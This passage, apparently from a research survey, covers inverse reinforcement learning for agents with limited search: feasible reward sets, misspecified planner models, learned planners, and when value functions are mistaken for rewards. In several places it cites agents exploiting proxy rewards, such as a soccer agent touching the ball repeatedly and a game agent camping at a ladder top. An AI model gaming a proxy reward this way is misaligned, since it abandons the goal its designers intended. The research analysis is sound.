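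| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows matter most for hidden search. None of the demonstrators in that group planned well, but each had found something the others had missed, and the constraints combined their knowledge. By contrast, maximum entropy IRL treated a portal as unattractive when most demonstrators ignored it.

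The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

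In both experiments, the researchers tested only one reward from the set, chosen because it most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. In the language experiment, the baseline was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. This gave the method evidence that "unknown" is bad, while maximum entropy IRL had only the demonstrations, in which "unknown" was common. Some of the method's advantage probably comes from that extra information.

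### When the agent's search is for information

Economists have a longer tradition of reporting the whole set of utility functions that fit. In *revealed preference* theory, they first test whether any utility function could explain a person's choices. If a shopper buys basket A when B costs less, and on another day buys B when A costs less, no utility function that always favours having more can explain both purchases. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, turns this test into a list of inequalities, and each solution to them gives a utility function that fits. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, argues that a single estimate is not useful here, because any increasing transformation of a utility function predicts the same choices.

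A later version of the theory, which Krishnamurthy takes from Caplin and Dean (2015), covers agents whose search is hidden. The agent does not know the state of the world $x$. It decides how carefully to look, incurs a penalty for looking, receives evidence, and acts on it. The analyst sees the true state and the action, but not the evidence or how carefully the agent looked. The agent must face at least two environments with different rewards and the same penalties for looking, because almost anything fits a single environment.

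The analyst looks for utilities $u_m(x,a)$ and search costs $z_m$, one set for each environment $m$, that satisfy two conditions. The agent must never gain by replacing one of its actions with another:

$$\sum_x p_m(x|a)\,\big[u_m(x,a')-u_m(x,a)\big]\le 0\quad\text{for all } a,a'.$$

Here $p_m(x|a)$ is how often the state was $x$ when the agent chose $a$. It must also never gain by looking as carefully as it did in some other environment $l$:

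$$G_m(m)-z_m\;\ge\;G_m(l)-z_l\quad\text{for all } l,m,$$

where $G_m(l)$ is the expected utility in environment $m$ of acting as well as possible on what the actions in environment $l$ reveal. The theorem is exact. A solution exists if and only if the behaviour could have come from an agent that chooses both its attention and its actions optimally.

For example, an inspector judges parts, half of which are faulty. A correct judgement is worth 1 in the toy factory and 5 in the aircraft factory, and the inspector is right 70% of the time with toys and 90% of the time with aircraft parts. The extra care that raises accuracy from 70% to 90% would have added 0.2 per part in the toy factory, where the inspector didn't take it, so it must cost at least 0.2. It added 1 per part in the aircraft factory, where the inspector did take it, so it must cost at most 1. The analyst can therefore report that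 the extra care costs between 0.2 and 1 without knowing what the inspector looked at. If the two accuracies had been swapped, the extra care would have to cost both at least 1 and at most 0.2, and the analyst would reject the model.

The rejection depends on knowing what correct judgements are worth. An analyst who doesn't know this could fit the reversed record by supposing that the inspector cares more about toys. Krishnamurthy acknowledges that the test loses its specificity when utilities and costs are both unknown, because a constant utility with zero search cost always passes. Requiring every inequality to hold by some margin excludes that solution, but the analyst has to choose the margin.

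Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same inequalities to agents that gather evidence step by step and decide when to stop. These agents resemble a planner that decides when it has searched enough, and the analyst doesn't need to see when each one stopped. But the test can establish only "relative optimality", meaning that no observed agent would do better with another's strategy. Agents that all stop too early in similar ways can still pass.

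This approach assumes that the agent chooses its search well, given the time or computation it takes, whereas the bound $\varepsilon$ assumes nothing about the search. A chess player who habitually spends too long on easy positions and too little time on hard ones violates this assumption. The bound would cover that player if the observer knew how much worse the habit made the player's moves.

### Where the bound comes from

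The main difficulty with $\varepsilon$ is that it measures loss in units of the reward the observer is trying to find. To know that Ben loses at most 0.05, the observer must already know something about how much he values his options. If action 1 is better by 0.2, Ben loses 0.1, and the 0.05 bound excludes the true reward.

The data would not reveal this error, because the constant reward satisfies every bound and so the set is never empty, however unrealistic the bounds are. If the observer sets $\varepsilon$ to zero for both demonstrators, only $x=0$ remains, and two people who make mistakes seem indifferent. Kim and colleagues suggest that observers who don't know the bounds start with mild ones and tighten them while monitoring performance on held-out data. They list better ways of choosing the bounds as future work. In their experiments they used 0.1 for every demonstrator, regardless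 of what it knew.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, study advertisers who bid repeatedly for space beside search results, and infer what a click is worth to each advertiser without assuming how it learns to bid. They define an advertiser's regret as how much better it would have done by always making the best single bid. They report every pair of value and regret that fits the bidding data, so they don't have to state $\varepsilon$ in advance. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, presents this "rationalizable set" as a way to infer preferences without assuming that the players have reached equilibrium.

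For example, an advertiser gets 10 clicks for \$10. A higher bid would have brought 15 clicks for \$25, and a lower one 6 clicks for \$4. If a click is worth $v$ dollars and regret is at most $\varepsilon$ dollars, then

$$1.5-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\;\le\; v\;\le\; 3+\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

An advertiser with no regret values a click at \$1.50 to \$3, and an advertiser with a regret of \$2 values it at \$1 to \$3.40. Readers can choose the level of regret they find believable. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) gets a single answer by taking the value that makes regret smallest, which amounts to assuming that the bidder is as competent as is consistent with the record.

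The same rule fails for Ana and Ben because it would choose $x=0$, where neither loses anything. It works better in auctions because the analyst already knows most of the utility function, which is the value of the clicks minus the price paid. Money fixes the scale, and an advertiser who pays for worthless clicks has high regret. Few of the things people want have a price like this.

### Acting on a set

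A helper sometimes needs only the set of evaluation functions that fit the agent's actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares sources of data by whether the ambiguity they leave matters for the task.

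When it does matter, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as true, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task, and the helper can use it to judge whether any action is safe.

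With Ana's data alone, $x$ lies between −0.0625 and 0.25, and the safest policy is to take action 1 with probability 0.8, which has a worst average loss of 0.05. Ana already does this, so the helper has learned only to copy her. Adding Ben's data lowers the probability to 0.62 and the worst average loss to 0.038, which is slightly better than copying either of them could guarantee. A helper that picked $x=-0.06$ from the values that fit both people's data would always take action 2 and could lose 0.1 on average.

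Guarding against the worst case in this way makes a helper too cautious, especially in situations the demonstrators never faced, where the data constrain the rewards least. A helper can be less cautious if it assumes more. Kim and colleagues offer an optional penalty on actions that no demonstrator took, which removes many useless rewards from the set. But demonstrators whose search is limited may all have missed a good option, and the penalty would then teach the helper to avoid that option instead of pointing it out.

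Knowing that one demonstrator does better than another is a safer addition. If the observer learns that Ana earns at least 0.02 more than Ben on average, then $0.3x\ge 0.02$, so $x$ is at least 0.067. This narrows the range to between 0.067 and 0.1, and action 1 is better. But someone has to supply that comparison, because the observer cannot infer it from Ana's and Ben's choices.

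## What a wrong model of the search costs, and whether the planner can be learned

An observer who needs one evaluation function instead of a set has to assume a model of how the agent plans. Nobody has an exact model of how a person plans. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences, better psychology will steadily improve value learning, but if they can cause large errors, even a much-improved model could lead to badly wrong preferences. Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a model by training a neural network to plan as the person does. Most of this work infers a reward function and treats limited search as one of several ways to fall short of the best policy.

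### A procrastinator misread

Steinhardt and Evans's example of 99 boring days showed that predictive accuracy can favour the wrong account. They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The observer tries to infer $R$ from her daily choices.

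A perfect planner would do the task on day 1 if $R$ is above 1, and otherwise never. Alice waits until day 9 and then does it. People who discount the future hyperbolically behave like this, because delay reduces the value of things steeply at first and more gently later. Suppose something $t$ days away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its full value, $R$ is 4, and the reward arrives on day 10. On day 8, working at once is worth $-1+4/3=0.33$ to Alice and working the next day is worth $-1/2+4/3=0.83$, so she waits. She waits on every earlier day for the same reason. On day 9 she can't postpone the task any longer, and she does it because working is worth $-1+4/2=1$.

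Suppose an observer assumes that Alice plans perfectly apart from softmax noise. If she wanted the reward, another day's delay would lose her almost nothing, so each wait would have a probability of about one half, and six in a row about 1 in 64. If she placed no value on the task, each wait would have a probability of 0.88 with $\beta=2$, and six in a row about 0.47. Six waits are therefore roughly 30 times as likely if she is indifferent. In the simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, this observer was very confident after six days that Alice did not care about the task. When she finished it on day 9, the estimate of $R$ returned to roughly its starting point, because the model now treated her whole record as noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

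That model had the advantage that its list of possible planners included the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student for whom the same list would fail. The student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who can explain this only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, when the student misjudged how long the work would take.

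### Which errors are harmless

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes about the planner still let an observer with unlimited data infer an acceptable reward function. They call an assumed planner robust to an error if the observer still infers an acceptable function whatever the agent's true one is. Their weaker standard for acceptability requires the inferred function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger standard also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

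| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann model does well on the weaker standard because it tolerates almost any form of noise. But a limited search can make a worse action the most likely choice, so the guarantee doesn't cover the chess player who misses the five-move combination 70% of the time or the one-step planner who takes L at the fork.

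A wrong noise level does little harm because it only rescales the reward function. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the loss from treating an agent with a different $\beta$ as an expert grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mistakes about $\beta$ cause very little loss.

Errors about the transitions or the discount rate are much more harmful. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the transitions or the discount rate, nothing can guarantee a difference below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. This holds for all three planners in the table and probably for most others.

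Suppose, for example, that the observer's transition model says an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, but A really happens 51% of the time. Only the average reward affects behaviour, so adding 1,000 to the reward for A and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for B doesn't change what the observer's model predicts. Under the true probabilities, the same change adds 20 to the action's average reward. The observer has no evidence against such an adjustment, so the inferred function may contain one.

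A wrong discount rate causes similar trouble through the function $\Phi$, which adds rewards on entering and leaving states. If the agent's discount rate is $\gamma$ and the observer assumes $\gamma'$, the observer cannot rule out an extra reward of

$$\gamma'\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma'-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets makes no difference to the agent, but the last term is a bonus for entering $s'$. If the rates are 0.95 and 0.96 and $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000, the bonus is 10.

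These errors can stay hidden as long as the observer keeps the wrong settings and plans in the same environment. Under the Boltzmann model, the inferred rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour with those settings, so the observer still finds the right actions. The errors appear when someone corrects the discount rate or uses the rewards in a different environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) learns the discount rate from behaviour instead of guessing it, but more reward functions fit the behaviour when the rate is unknown.

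Skalse and Abate also prove that no planner model whose policies change smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small reward error after a small change in behaviour. For example, an agent with $\beta=1$ that values one action 0.001 more than another picks the preferred action 50.025% of the time. A tiny change in its behaviour would reverse the inferred preference, but this matters little because the agent hardly cares which action it takes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which few agents are likely to have.

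### How fast the error grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a bad case. They measure the error in the planner model by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the policies become more different. For tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, they show that an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a reward error close to the largest possible. Their proof uses an invented agent that, under one particular reward function, is enormously more likely to take actions almost identical to the recorded ones. These actions cover such a narrow range that the policy as a whole barely changes. A real agent's habits are unlikely to match an observer's data this closely.

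Their main result rules out such agents. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the agent's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The constant $c$ is positive only if the logarithm of every action's probability curves downwards, by at least a fixed amount, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher one can't make them more likely to choose it again. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that violates it. The bound limits the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the largest error the bound allows.

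The guarantee is weak for short-sighted agents. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.95, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a divergence of 100, which rules out almost nothing. Their experiments in three small grids are more informative. Simulated agents could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal of unknown value. Some agents undervalued the future, and others underestimated the 30% chance of slipping sideways. An observer who assumed noisy optimality misjudged the goal's value, but the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

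Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players and blended it, in growing proportions, into a near-optimal planner model. The error in the inferred position shrank as the blend came closer to the players' behaviour. This progress is idealised because each step moves the model straight towards the right answer, which psychologists improving a theory cannot ensure.

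Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits best, though the data rarely determine one. They also object to comparing reward functions by the distance between their parameters, because functions with similar parameters can recommend very different behaviour. The first objection explains most of the conflict between the two papers. In the grid and Lunar Lander experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, so the inferred reward could not include an arbitrary $\Phi$, and a small error about the discount rate was tolerable. An observer who lets every state have its own reward does not have that protection.

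Larger errors can make observing the agent worse than not observing it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with various biases, including one that adds up rewards for only $h$ steps. Their observer used exact Bayesian inference, so only its planner model could be at fault. An observer who treated biased agents as Boltzmann planners could end up further from the truth than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann observer infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one.

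But the model did not have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even an observer who confused a cut-off after $h$ steps with a steep discount rate did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. So an observer who knows that people stop searching early, but not exactly where, can still gain by including a limited search in the model.

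A limited search can even reveal more about the reward function than a perfect one, provided the observer models the search correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, where lower is better and an observer who learns nothing scores $\ln 4\approx 1.386$. The loss was 0.690 for a driver who planned three steps ahead and 1.383 for one who planned seven. The seven-step driver merged between two cars under all four reward functions. The three-step driver did the same unless speed mattered a lot, when it went off the road to overtake.

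### Training a network to plan like the agent

To avoid choosing a bias in advance, Shah and colleagues represented the planner by a value iteration network, a neural network built to resemble a standard planning algorithm called value iteration. The algorithm works out what each square of a grid is worth by repeating two steps. It computes the value of every action from the rewards and the current values of neighbouring squares, then gives each square the value of its best action. Each round carries information one square further. The network has the same structure but learns the weights in the first step. If it learns to give distant rewards too little weight, for example, it plans short-sightedly.

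The network takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each action in each square. Its weights represent the planner. Because the output changes smoothly with both the weights and the rewards, gradient descent can fit either one to the agent's actions if the other is known.

To get around the impossibility theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues assumed that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. Each led to a method:

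- *Some rewards are known.* The observer trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and infers the rewards in 1,000 new tasks.
- *The agent is close to optimal.* The observer first trains the planner on simulated optimal agents and uses it to make a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

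They tested both methods on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. There were six kinds of simulated agent. One was optimal and one looked only a short way ahead. Two discounted hyperbolically, one of them unaware that its preferences would change and the other planning around its future temptations. The last two overestimated or underestimated how likely the most probable outcome was. Each kind came in a version that always took what it thought was the best action and a noisy version that followed the softmax rule. The table gives the reward that an optimal planner earns by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

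| Agent | Network trained to be optimal | Network trained to be Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, agent near optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Optimal, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Short-sighted, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

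Among the methods that used a network, learning the planner was clearly better on average than assuming one. The last column gives results for an exact calculation that assumes a near-optimal agent, used in place of the network. For the optimal agent, this raised the score to 98.1%, about ten points above either learning method. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases gained much less than giving up exact planning lost.

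Shah and colleagues' full results support this only for agents without noise. The exact planner did better than the method with known rewards for all six noiseless agents, averaging 95.8% against 86.6%, even though its assumption was wrong for five of them. It probably did well because even a biased agent usually ends up at a valuable square, and an observer who identifies that square has learned most of what matters. For the noisy agents, the exact planner averaged 48.1% and the learned planner 92.5%. They tested only one exact planner, so the comparison does not show how well exact planning would work with a noise level fitted to the agent.

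The network was weak because it ran for only ten rounds, which Shah later told Filan was probably too few for it to represent optimal planning on these grids. Adding a layer to the part that processes rewards had already improved it considerably. The loss therefore reflects one small network and is weak evidence about learned planners in general.

#### The best predictor learned nothing

Shah and colleagues also dropped both of the further assumptions and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch. They then measured how well each method predicted the agent's actions after they had moved the walls. These are the results for the optimal agent without noise:

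| Method | Actions predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards trained together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The methods' ranking by prediction accuracy is the exact reverse of their ranking by reward earned. All the prediction scores are low because several actions are often equally good, but that cannot explain why the method that predicted best earned almost no reward. It earned the same 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that its inferred rewards hardly depended on the agents' behaviour and that its planner alone accounted for that behaviour. An observer who chose among these methods by held-out accuracy would pick the worst one, which is much stronger evidence for Steinhardt and Evans's warning than an imagined example.

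### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark without a planner. They used examples of behaviour with known rewards to train a network that takes a policy as input and returns the rewards directly. With 5,000 training examples, it came close to the maximum for every kind of agent and matched or beat the method of Shah and colleagues in every condition. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the older method lost accuracy both when its network approximated the agent's planning and when gradient descent worked backwards through that approximation.

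When some rewards are known, an observer can therefore handle unknown biases without the loss of accuracy that Shah and colleagues found in 2019. But the new method avoids the learned planner rather than improving it, and nobody seems to have rerun the 2019 benchmark with a stronger one. The method also gives the observer no model of the agent's search, which a helper would still need to point out what someone overlooked.

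The method works even when the agent doesn't appear to be trying to earn the reward. In one robotics test, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that assume good demonstrations made no progress. In another test, the arm reached for the mirror image of the goal. An observer could never tell from actions alone that an agent reliably does the opposite of what it wants, but the method handles such an agent without difficulty once it has examples with known rewards.

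Those examples are the hardest part to obtain. For the picking task with an especially misleading kind of demonstration, the score was 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, and 0.02 after training on 80 tasks with 100 each. Where labels were missing, the network sometimes predicted rewards that did not exist, and the robot then exploited them. All the labels came from a simulator, but no simulator can provide them for a person. Chan and colleagues point out that experimenters who asked people for their reward functions would need a theory of human bias to interpret the answers. Filan suggests a partial solution from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility.

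The behaviour must also come from the same planning process in training and in use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes their policy stays fixed. Someone who played the training tasks as a beginner may search quite differently a month later, and a network trained on those early games would then make wrong inferences from the person's later play.

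### When the choice of planner matters

The planner model matters least when the agent's favourite action is usually the best one, as it probably is for taxi drivers on familiar streets. A simple reward function also helps, because it has few parameters that an error in the planner model can distort. Even the flexible reward that Kim and colleagues inferred in the crossing and driving games changed only modestly when they added limited foresight, though this doesn't show that either version is right.

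Mistakes about which options the agent considered are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic. An observer is likely to make this mistake when the agent's search skips continuations, because the observer will treat every overlooked option as a rejected one. Shah told Filan that a Boltzmann observer has to invent some reason why the person wanted the result of a systematic mistake.

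The harm done by a wrong model of the search depends as much on how the inferred scores are used as on the size of the error. At the fork between L and R, an observer who wrongly assumes a one-step search ranks $s_R$ above $s_L$, the reverse of the agent's scores. A helper that uses this ranking at the same fork still takes R, as the agent would want. But if it has to choose between two states that look like $s_L$ and $s_R$ and that end the game at once, it picks the one the agent likes less.

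## Whether an evaluation function is what the agent values

An observer with the right model of the search might recover the agent's evaluation function exactly and still not know what the agent wants. A chess player who scores a queen at nine pawns will give it up for checkmate, because the nine is only an estimate of how much a queen helps to win. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) similarly argue that a system that watches someone capture queens should learn that the person's only goal is to win.

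### From values back to rewards

If the evaluation function gives exact values, it contains the reward. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from a state's value leaves the state's own reward:

$$R(s)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'|s)\,V(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation rearranged, with $P_\pi$ giving the transition probabilities under the agent's usual policy. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, each value function then matches exactly one reward function that depends only on the state.

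Suppose someone alternates between cooking and eating, with $\gamma=0.5$, and the exact values are 2 for cooking and 4 for eating. The reward is then $2-0.5\times4=0$ for cooking and $4-0.5\times2=3$ for eating. The person scores cooking half as high as eating, but only because cooking leads to the meal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive a similar formula for rewards that also depend on the action. Their agent gets a bonus for varying its choices, which makes the softmax rule the best policy:

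$$R(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The agent's actions supply the first term but don't constrain $V$. With 100 states and four actions, the observer has to find 400 rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the choice probabilities in each state sum to 1. The missing 100 correspond to the values of the states, and an observer who learned those values in some other way would have the whole reward function.

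However, an agent that could compute exact values would not need to search. Suppose its scores are $V+e$, where $e$ is the error in each state. The subtraction then returns

$$R(s)+e(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'|s)\,e(s'),$$

which presents the errors as if they were rewards. If the person overrates cooking and scores it at 5, the inferred reward is 3 for cooking and 1.5 for eating. This does no harm while the person can only alternate. But suppose a helper finds a way to keep the person cooking without a break. By the inferred rewards, endless cooking is worth $3/(1-0.5)=6$ and alternating is worth 5. The helper keeps the person at the stove, where the true reward is zero.

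Piece counting in chess gives stranger results. Without discounting, the formula subtracts the next position's score from the current position's, so a position where the player is about to win a rook gets a reward of −5, and one just before the player sacrifices a queen gets a reward of 9.

An agent's scores can differ from the exact values without being mistaken. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) shows that exact values are the best scores for a planner that examines every continuation to a fixed depth. A planner that samples continuations may do better with other scores, which partly compensate for its sampling errors. Subtracting the exact values from the agent's scores would make this compensation look like a preference the agent doesn't have.

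### Potential-based shaping

Some changes to a reward function don't change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell identified an important family of these changes in 1999, in work on training artificial agents. Trainers often add rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, but these rewards can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

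Potential-based shaping prevents this. The trainer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is the same $\Phi$ that makes rewards ambiguous in IRL. Over $H$ steps, the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as $H$ grows, so an agent with unlimited foresight ranks its options as before. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that only potential-based additions preserve the best policies whatever the transitions and the original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to some cases in which the trainer knows only which transitions are possible. In a single known environment, other changes can also leave the best policy intact. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*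 (2026), people sometimes misread the converse as meaning that every useful addition must be potential-based.

The inferred reward for cooking went wrong because it was a fixed reward of 3 for being at the stove, which matched a proper shaping term only as long as eating always came next. A proper shaping term would have given 1.5 for each step of uninterrupted cooking. Endless cooking would then have been worth 3 and alternating 5, so the helper would have chosen correctly.

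For an agent that searches only a few steps, the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ does not vanish. Suppose there is no discounting, and L gives a reward of 1 at once and nothing later, while R gives nothing at once and 5 on the next step, after which the game ends. A planner that adds up both steps takes R, and one that counts only the first step takes L. If the state after R has a potential of 4 and every other state has a potential of 0, R's rewards become 4 at once and 1 afterwards. The total is still 5, but the one-step planner now takes R too.

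The potential here acts as an evaluation function, and Sorg and colleagues prove that a potential can replace any evaluation function in this way, at any finite search depth. An observer who sees a short-sighted agent take R therefore can't tell whether the 4 is something the agent values or its estimate of what comes next.

Potentials also resemble beliefs when an agent is still learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates.

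Two reward functions with the same best policy can thus differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, trained a standard learning program on a 5-by-5 grid with three such functions. It learned faster from a shaped reward than from the original. With a reward inferred by maximum entropy IRL, it got stuck before reaching the goal. The shaped reward had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers computed its potential from the true optimal values.

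### Prediction and assistance

Loftin and Roberts want only to predict what an agent will do, for uses such as computer security and driver assistance, so it doesn't matter to them whether an evaluation function describes the agent's aims or its estimates, as long as the predictions are right. They expect an evaluation function to be simpler than a rule that lists an action for every state, so an observer should be able to learn it from fewer examples and then use planning to predict the agent's actions in states it has not yet faced.

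A formal result supports separating prediction from the discovery of aims. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a reward that fits experts in two environments also produces the best behaviour in a third, even if the experts' true reward remains unknown. But a function can predict a person well without being safe to maximise. For example, a machine that treated material as the aim of chess could delay checkmate to promote pawns to queens.

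Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go in an example with three states. The common state is worth 0, a stepping stone is worth $-1$, and a goal is worth a large amount $M$. From the goal, the agent always returns to the common state, which it can leave only with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

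Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 0.001. The best plan is to keep moving, which earns 99 every 1,002 steps on average, or about 0.1 per step. Suppose the machine scores the stepping stone at 0.2 instead of −1. By that score, staying there earns 0.2 per step, while the full cycle still earns about 0.1. The machine therefore stays and actually loses 1 per step, the worst average any policy can produce. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of the value function mixed into the machine's reward, however small, this happens once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

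Whether the value function is a good guide depends on how far ahead the machine looks. In this example, the exact values relative to the average reward are −0.2 for the common state, 98.6 for the stepping stone and 99.7 for the goal. A machine that moves to the next state with the higher value goes from the stepping stone to the goal, as it should. A machine that treats the values as rewards and maximises them over the long run stays on the stepping stone to collect 98.6 at every step. The values already include future rewards, so the second machine counts those rewards again at each step.

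A common way of learning rewards makes this mistake. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they judge each clip by the rewards in it. Suppose two clips start in the same state, last one step, and end in different states. If people also consider what will happen after the clips end, the starting state's reward cancels and their choice depends on the difference in value between the end states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough such comparisons, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

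They find the same pattern in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there.

This danger arises only in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to revisit. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value.

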